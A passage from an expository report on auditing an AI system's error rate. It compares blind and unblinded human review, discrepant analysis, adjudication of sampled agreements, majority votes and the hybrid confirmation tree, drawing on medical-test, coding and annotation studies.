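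Hiding the source of the labels stops an expert from favouring people over machines, or the reverse, but the labels can still suggest answers. An expert who sees "mind reading" and "overgeneralization" will look for those two and may never consider a third. Hiding the source can also make little difference to how much people rely on a machine. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, people followed GPT-4's suggestions about as closely when the screen didn't mention AI. The students who corrected parser output for Berzak and colleagues didn't know its source either, and they still left parser errors uncorrected.

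Sharma and colleagues sampled only disagreements, which suits a comparison of two sets of labels but leaves out every case where the human and machine labels shared the same mistake. The experts split almost evenly between the two, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. One expert rejected both labels in 45 percent of cases, while the other two did so in 5 and 9 percent. Agreement among the three was low (kappa 0.20). A blind review, in which each expert chose from the full list of distortions, would have shown whether the other two also preferred different answers or agreed with one of the labels offered.

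### The time blinding takes

Researchers who try both blinded and unblinded review sometimes decide that blinding isn't worth the extra time. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked two annotators whether each of 24 emotions and similar qualities applied to short Polish texts. For the first 40 texts, the annotators saw a language model's labels and corrected them. They agreed with the model, and with each other, on 70 to 80 percent of labels. The researchers then hid the model's labels. Agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer, so they went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

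That was a defensible way to get corrected labels cheaply, but it is a weak test of blinding. Only two annotators took part, and they had seen the model's labels for 40 texts before they worked blind, so they may have kept following some of its labelling patterns. A slight fall in agreement can also mean a proportionally larger rise in disagreements, which is the figure an auditor cares about. If agreement fell from 75 to 72 percent, for instance, the annotators would have reported 12 percent more disagreements.

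In the published scores, each annotator agreed with the model (0.82 and 0.80) slightly more than with the other annotator (0.79). This pattern would appear if both annotators copied from the same labels, but also if the model's labels fell between theirs. One of the two blind annotators in the hallucination study also agreed with the grader more than with the other annotator.

Studies differ on how much time reviewers lose when they can't see the AI's output. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people marking opinions in text took 24 seconds per example with AI suggestions and 35 without, so hiding the suggestions added 44 percent. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, fact-checkers took only 8 percent longer when they couldn't see GPT-4o's estimate. Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would save time but found no saving. They cite an earlier study in which people coding interviews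 spent longer with AI suggestions than without. Suggestions probably save the most time when they spare people typing or marking up text. A yes-or-no verdict spares a reviewer only a click, so any time saved by seeing it comes mainly from reading or thinking less.

Even a 50 percent increase can be worthwhile for an audit. Suppose the company has the budget for either 500 reviews with the verdict visible or 333 blind ones. The model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and reviewers who see the verdicts miss half of its errors. The larger audit will estimate the error rate at about 5 percent, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the true rate will lie well outside the margin. If blind reviewers catch every error and an adjudicator removes their false positives, the smaller audit will estimate the rate at about 10 percent, with a margin of 3.2 points. Real blind reviewers also miss some errors,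 but the true rate would still fall within the margin even if they missed a quarter of them.

### Documents too long to read

Full blinding assumes that reviewers can read what the machine read. When each case is a 300-page contract or a week of an AI agent's activity, they may need the machine to point them to the relevant passage. The company can then partially blind them by showing the passage but hiding the verdict.

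The fact-checking experiments give this some support, because people were less likely to accept the AI's mistakes when shown evidence without a verdict than when shown the AI's explanations.

Guidance on what to check may help little once the reviewer has seen the machine's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and could research it online. Half also received research questions from the same model, meant to help them check its claims. This guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. No group received the guidance without the answer, a form of partial blinding that might have worked better.

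If the model supplies a passage only when it finds a fault, the passage can reveal the verdict. The company should ask the model for the three most relevant passages in every document, whether it passed or failed, and display them in the same way. It should also remove any comments and avoid highlighting the offending words.

Partial blinding doesn't help reviewers catch what the machine missed. If the model missed a clause on page 212, the passages it selects will probably come from other pages, and the reviewer will miss the clause too. Radiologists likewise missed cancers that the detection program left unmarked.

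To estimate how many errors can't be seen from the passages, the company can have other reviewers read a random subset of the documents in full. Suppose passage readers find 8 wrong verdicts in 100 documents, and full readers find those 8 and another 4. A third of the known errors then could not be seen from the passages, and the company can raise its error estimate for the remaining documents by half. A fraction based on only 12 errors is very uncertain. The company should not show the full readers which passages the machine used, because they may then search the rest of the document less carefully.

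## What can be concluded when a blind reviewer and the machine disagree?

When a blind reviewer and a machine give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and it is often the reviewer. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong on 2 percent of cases and the reviewer on 10 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 116 of 1,000 cases, but the machine is wrong in only 18 of those. A company that counted every disagreement as a machine error would report an error rate of 11.6 percent, almost six times the true rate.

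An adjudicator who is always right would pick out the 18 and bring the reported rate down to 1.8 percent. The remaining 0.2 points are cases where the reviewer and the machine made the same mistake. They agreed, so nobody sent the case to the adjudicator. The number of such cases depends on how much their mistakes overlap:

| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated mistakes | Reviewer also fails on half the machine's errors |
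|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong, reviewer right | 18 | 10 |
| Machine right, reviewer wrong | 98 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Disputes | 116 | 100 |
| Error rate after adjudicating disputes (true rate 2%) | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer makes 100 mistakes in both columns, yet in the second column the audit finds only half of the machine's errors. The disputes show that the reviewer makes 80 more mistakes than the machine (98 − 18, or 90 − 10), because shared mistakes add equally to both totals, but they don't show what either total is.

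### Discrepant analysis

People who evaluate medical tests have argued about this problem for decades, because they often have to compare a new test with an older one that also makes mistakes. In **discrepant analysis**, they retest only the samples on which the two tests disagree, then recalculate the new test's accuracy as if every result the tests agreed on were correct. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against this because the agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by retesting only the disagreements, even when the retest is perfect.

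Retesting only the cases where the two tests disagree can't lower the new test's score. If the retest agrees with the new test, an apparent error is removed, and if it doesn't, the score stays the same. Errors that both tests made stay hidden. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that the recalculated figures are always higher than the original ones, though they may still be closer to the truth.

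Researchers still report such figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved. The new test's agreement with the comparison methods' positive results then rose to 95.3 percent. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated the disputes but left the performance figures unchanged.

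### Adjudicating some of the agreements

The remedy is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements as well. Hawkins and colleagues show how to do the calculation with an invented example of 3,000 samples, in which a perfect retest checks 200 of each kind. Their example is about sensitivity, but the same numbers give the new test's error rate:

| Result | Samples | New test wrong, among the 200 retested | Estimated errors by the new test |
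|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 5% | 90 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| Only the older test positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 540 |

The new test is wrong on 18 percent of samples. Someone who examined only the disputes would have found 390 errors, or 13 percent.

The company can estimate the machine's error rate by scaling up the errors found in the sampled agreements to all agreements, adding the errors found among the disputes, and dividing by the number of cases. If the adjudicator finds 10 machine errors in 100 disputes and 2 more in a sample of 200 of the 900 agreements, each error in the sample stands for 4.5, so the estimate is 19 errors in 1,000 cases, or 1.9 percent. One more or one fewer error in the sample would change the estimate by 0.45 percentage points.

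This noise limits how much work the method saves. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, 800 retests estimate sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 would without the older test. The company can't know in advance how much its audit will gain, because that depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer shares. If the reviewer shares half of them, 300 adjudications split this way give a margin of about 1.4 points, only slightly better than the 1.6 points from adjudicating 300 random cases. If their errors are unrelated, 316 adjudications give a margin of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 for the same number of random cases.

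The death-certificate study suggests that shared mistakes are common. The expert who had seen two coders' work marked roughly 1,135 errors, about 280 of them in codes on which the coders agreed. Harris and French later attributed 140 of the errors she marked to her own mistakes. Even if all 140 were in agreed codes, those codes would still contain about 14 percent of the remaining errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, coders who are wrong about 4 percent of the time would share only about 4 percent of their errors.

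### What the adjudicator sees

Adjudicators also make mistakes, and what they see affects which mistakes they make. An adjudicator who judges afresh sees only the case and the marking guide, as in a blind review. The company can mix the disputed cases with the sampled agreements so the adjudicator doesn't know which are disputed.

The company could instead show the adjudicator both answers without saying who gave them. With yes-or-no labels, the adjudicator would learn only that there was a dispute. Showing both answers matters more when there are many possible labels or when each answer comes with reasons.

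The death-certificate study, in which one expert saw two coders' work and another worked blind, gives some evidence of the effect. Both experts listed more than one acceptable set of codes for 114 certificates, in which the coders had disagreed on 131 codes. The expert who had seen the coders' work accepted both versions for 57 percent of these codes, and the blind expert for 40 percent. Accepting both versions ends the dispute without an error for either side, so showing an adjudicator both answers will tend to lower the confirmed error rate. Some of those acceptances may be right. Showing both answers can also discourage an adjudicator from considering a third, as it may have done for the psychology experts in Sharma and colleagues' study.

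An adjudicator who knows which answer is the machine's can also favour or distrust it. The effect may be small, since naming a machine as the source made little difference to the Greek teachers or to the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. But neither experiment asked people to choose between a machine's answer and a person's. An adjudicator who has heard that the machine is 98 percent accurate has good reason to side with it in most disputes, and would then confirm few of its errors.

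Clinics may tell the people settling a disagreement which verdict came from the machine, because they want the best decision. In the screening programme described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A mammogram went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the software gave it a risk score of 10. The meeting consisted of the same two radiologists, who had already judged the mammogram, and a programme director. All three could see the software's result.

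None of these studies compared all three kinds of adjudication on the same disputes. For estimating an error rate, judging afresh seems safest because neither answer can influence the adjudicator. Neither the original reviewer nor a second run of the model should settle the dispute. The FDA says of medical tests that repeating either original test provides no useful information about performance.

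### How far to trust a majority

Offices that can't afford an expert often let the majority decide. In the death-certificate study, according to Harris, a code was right 98.5 percent of the time when all three coders had chosen it independently, but slightly less than 80 percent of the time when only two had.

The makeup of the majority also mattered. Harris and French classed five of the coders as "poor" because almost 30 percent of their assignments had too many errors. When two good coders outvoted a poor one, the blind expert agreed only with the poor coder in 9 percent of cases. When a good coder and a poor one outvoted another good coder, she agreed only with the outvoted coder in 22 percent of cases.

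These results supported using fewer coders. In 1982, the National Center for Health Statistics replaced its three independent coders with two and used a third person only when they disagreed. Harris calculated that two coders would agree on more than 93 percent of codes and that the final code would still be right about 97 percent of the time. Together with smaller samples, the change cut the staff time spent measuring coding quality by 75 percent.

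Harris also wrote that the center could still produce unbiased estimates of coding quality, which is doubtful. Under the new system, nobody checked the codes on which two coders agreed, and the earlier study had found that checking only the disagreements gave the lowest error estimate of the methods it compared. Mistakes in 3 percent of the final codes may be acceptable for mortality statistics, but they can badly distort an estimate of the clerks' error rate if that rate is about 4 percent.

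When two people outvote an accurate machine, their agreement is weaker evidence of an error than when two coders outvote a third. Suppose a second blind reviewer, also wrong on a random 10 percent of cases, settles the 116 disputes. She will side with the first reviewer in about 16 of the 18 cases where the machine is wrong and in about 10 of the 98 where it is right. The two reviewers therefore outvote the machine about 26 times but are right in only about 16 of those cases. The audit's estimate of the machine's error rate is then 2.6 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent.

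### The hybrid confirmation tree

The same procedure raises the accuracy of the final labels in that example to 98.6 percent, from 98 percent for the machine alone. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study this procedure as a way of making decisions. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

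Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing data from six tasks on skin cancer, deepfake videos, re-arrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six tasks. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the tree can beat both the machine and the majority vote when people and the machine are about equally accurate and don't make too many of the same mistakes.

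*Beyond AI advice*, a second preprint (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with showing people the AI's answer. It uses more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, including the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. The tree was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

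The tree did better because people who received advice rarely changed their minds, even when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, this stubbornness helped them:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person kept or changed the answer after advice: correct | Second person decided: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The AI was right on 77 percent of all cases, so the tree gained more than it lost. In the bottom row, which matters more to an auditor, the second person chose the same wrong answer as the AI more than half the time without having seen the AI's answer, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI.

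The published averages can be used to estimate what would happen if an auditor counted the AI as wrong whenever the tree overruled it. On average, the AI was wrong on 23 of every 100 cases. The first person made the same mistake on about 10 of those and disagreed with the AI on the other 13, and the second person ruled against the AI on about 6 of the 13. The second person also overruled the AI on about 6 cases where it was right. The audit would therefore report an error rate of about 12 percent, around half the true rate, and about half of the errors it reported would be cases the AI got right. This is a rough calculation, because the ten datasets differ a lot.

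The tree's results also depend on who settles the disputes. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted the participants into three levels of skill. The tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than people judging with advice when the second person was highly skilled, but 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when that person was low-skilled. An office with few experts should therefore use them mainly for disputes, although an auditor will also need them to check some of the agreements.

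### When there is no agreed right answer

Some disputes have no single right answer. In the death-certificate study, at least one of the two experts listed more than one acceptable set of codes for 684 certificates, but both did so for only 114, so they often disagreed about which certificates were ambiguous. Majority decisions were also less reliable on those 684 certificates. When two coders outvoted a third, the blind expert accepted the outvoted code 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent on the other certificates.

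The company can ask adjudicators to record every label they would accept and mark the one they prefer. It can then count a verdict as wrong only if it isn't one of the labels they accept, and report separately how often the machine chose an acceptable label that wasn't the preferred one. If some disputes can't be settled, it can calculate the error rate twice, counting none of them as machine errors and then all of them. With 18 clear errors and 20 unsettled disputes in 1,000 cases, the error rate from these disputes is between 1.8 and 3.8 percent. The FDA suggests a similar approach for unclear medical test results, which developers can count once as positive and once as negative.

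When reasonable people differ on most cases, it may make more sense to ask whether the machine disagrees with them more than they disagree with one another. Calderon and colleagues designed a test for this that needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Suppose three of four people call a remark sarcastic and the fourth does not. When the test leaves out the fourth person, a model that calls the remark sarcastic agrees better with the other three, because it matches all of them and the fourth person matches none.

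For each person, the researchers compare the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as the person with the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. They give the model a small allowance because it costs less, and the model wins if the difference passes a statistical test. If it wins against at least half of the people, they consider it justified to use the model in place of a human annotator. At least one model met this threshold on nine of their ten datasets.

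A pass doesn't give the company an error rate. A model that shares a misreading with everyone in the group will do well. The people also have to work blind, since otherwise a model could pass because they had copied its labels.

### When the machine is better than its reviewers

As machines improve, a larger share of the disputes will come from reviewers' mistakes. The FDA warns that a new test will agree poorly with an older one whether the new test is better or worse, and that no statistical method can tell the two cases apart. More reviewers of the same quality won't help much either.

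One dataset in Berger and colleagues' comparison is an extreme example. People distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones correctly 51 percent of the time, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. They disagreed on about half of the reviews, and the AI was wrong in only about one in seven of those disputes. If a second person with the same accuracy as the first settled the disputes, and the mistakes were unrelated, the AI's measured error rate would be about 24 percent instead of 13 percent. This was also the only dataset where some forms of explained AI advice beat the tree.

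Researchers could score the AI on that task because they knew which reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor and which were fakes written by online workers. A company can build a similar test from cases whose answers it already knows, though a machine may be more or less accurate on invented cases than on real ones.

Later evidence can also settle a case. If the chatbot promises a refund, the company can check the order records and refund policy instead of asking another reviewer. Doctors can use a biopsy in the same way, but usually only for patients whom someone has flagged. In the breast-screening study with AI as a third reader, a case counted as negative if no further tests were recommended, so a cancer that both radiologists and the software missed could count as a correct result for all three.
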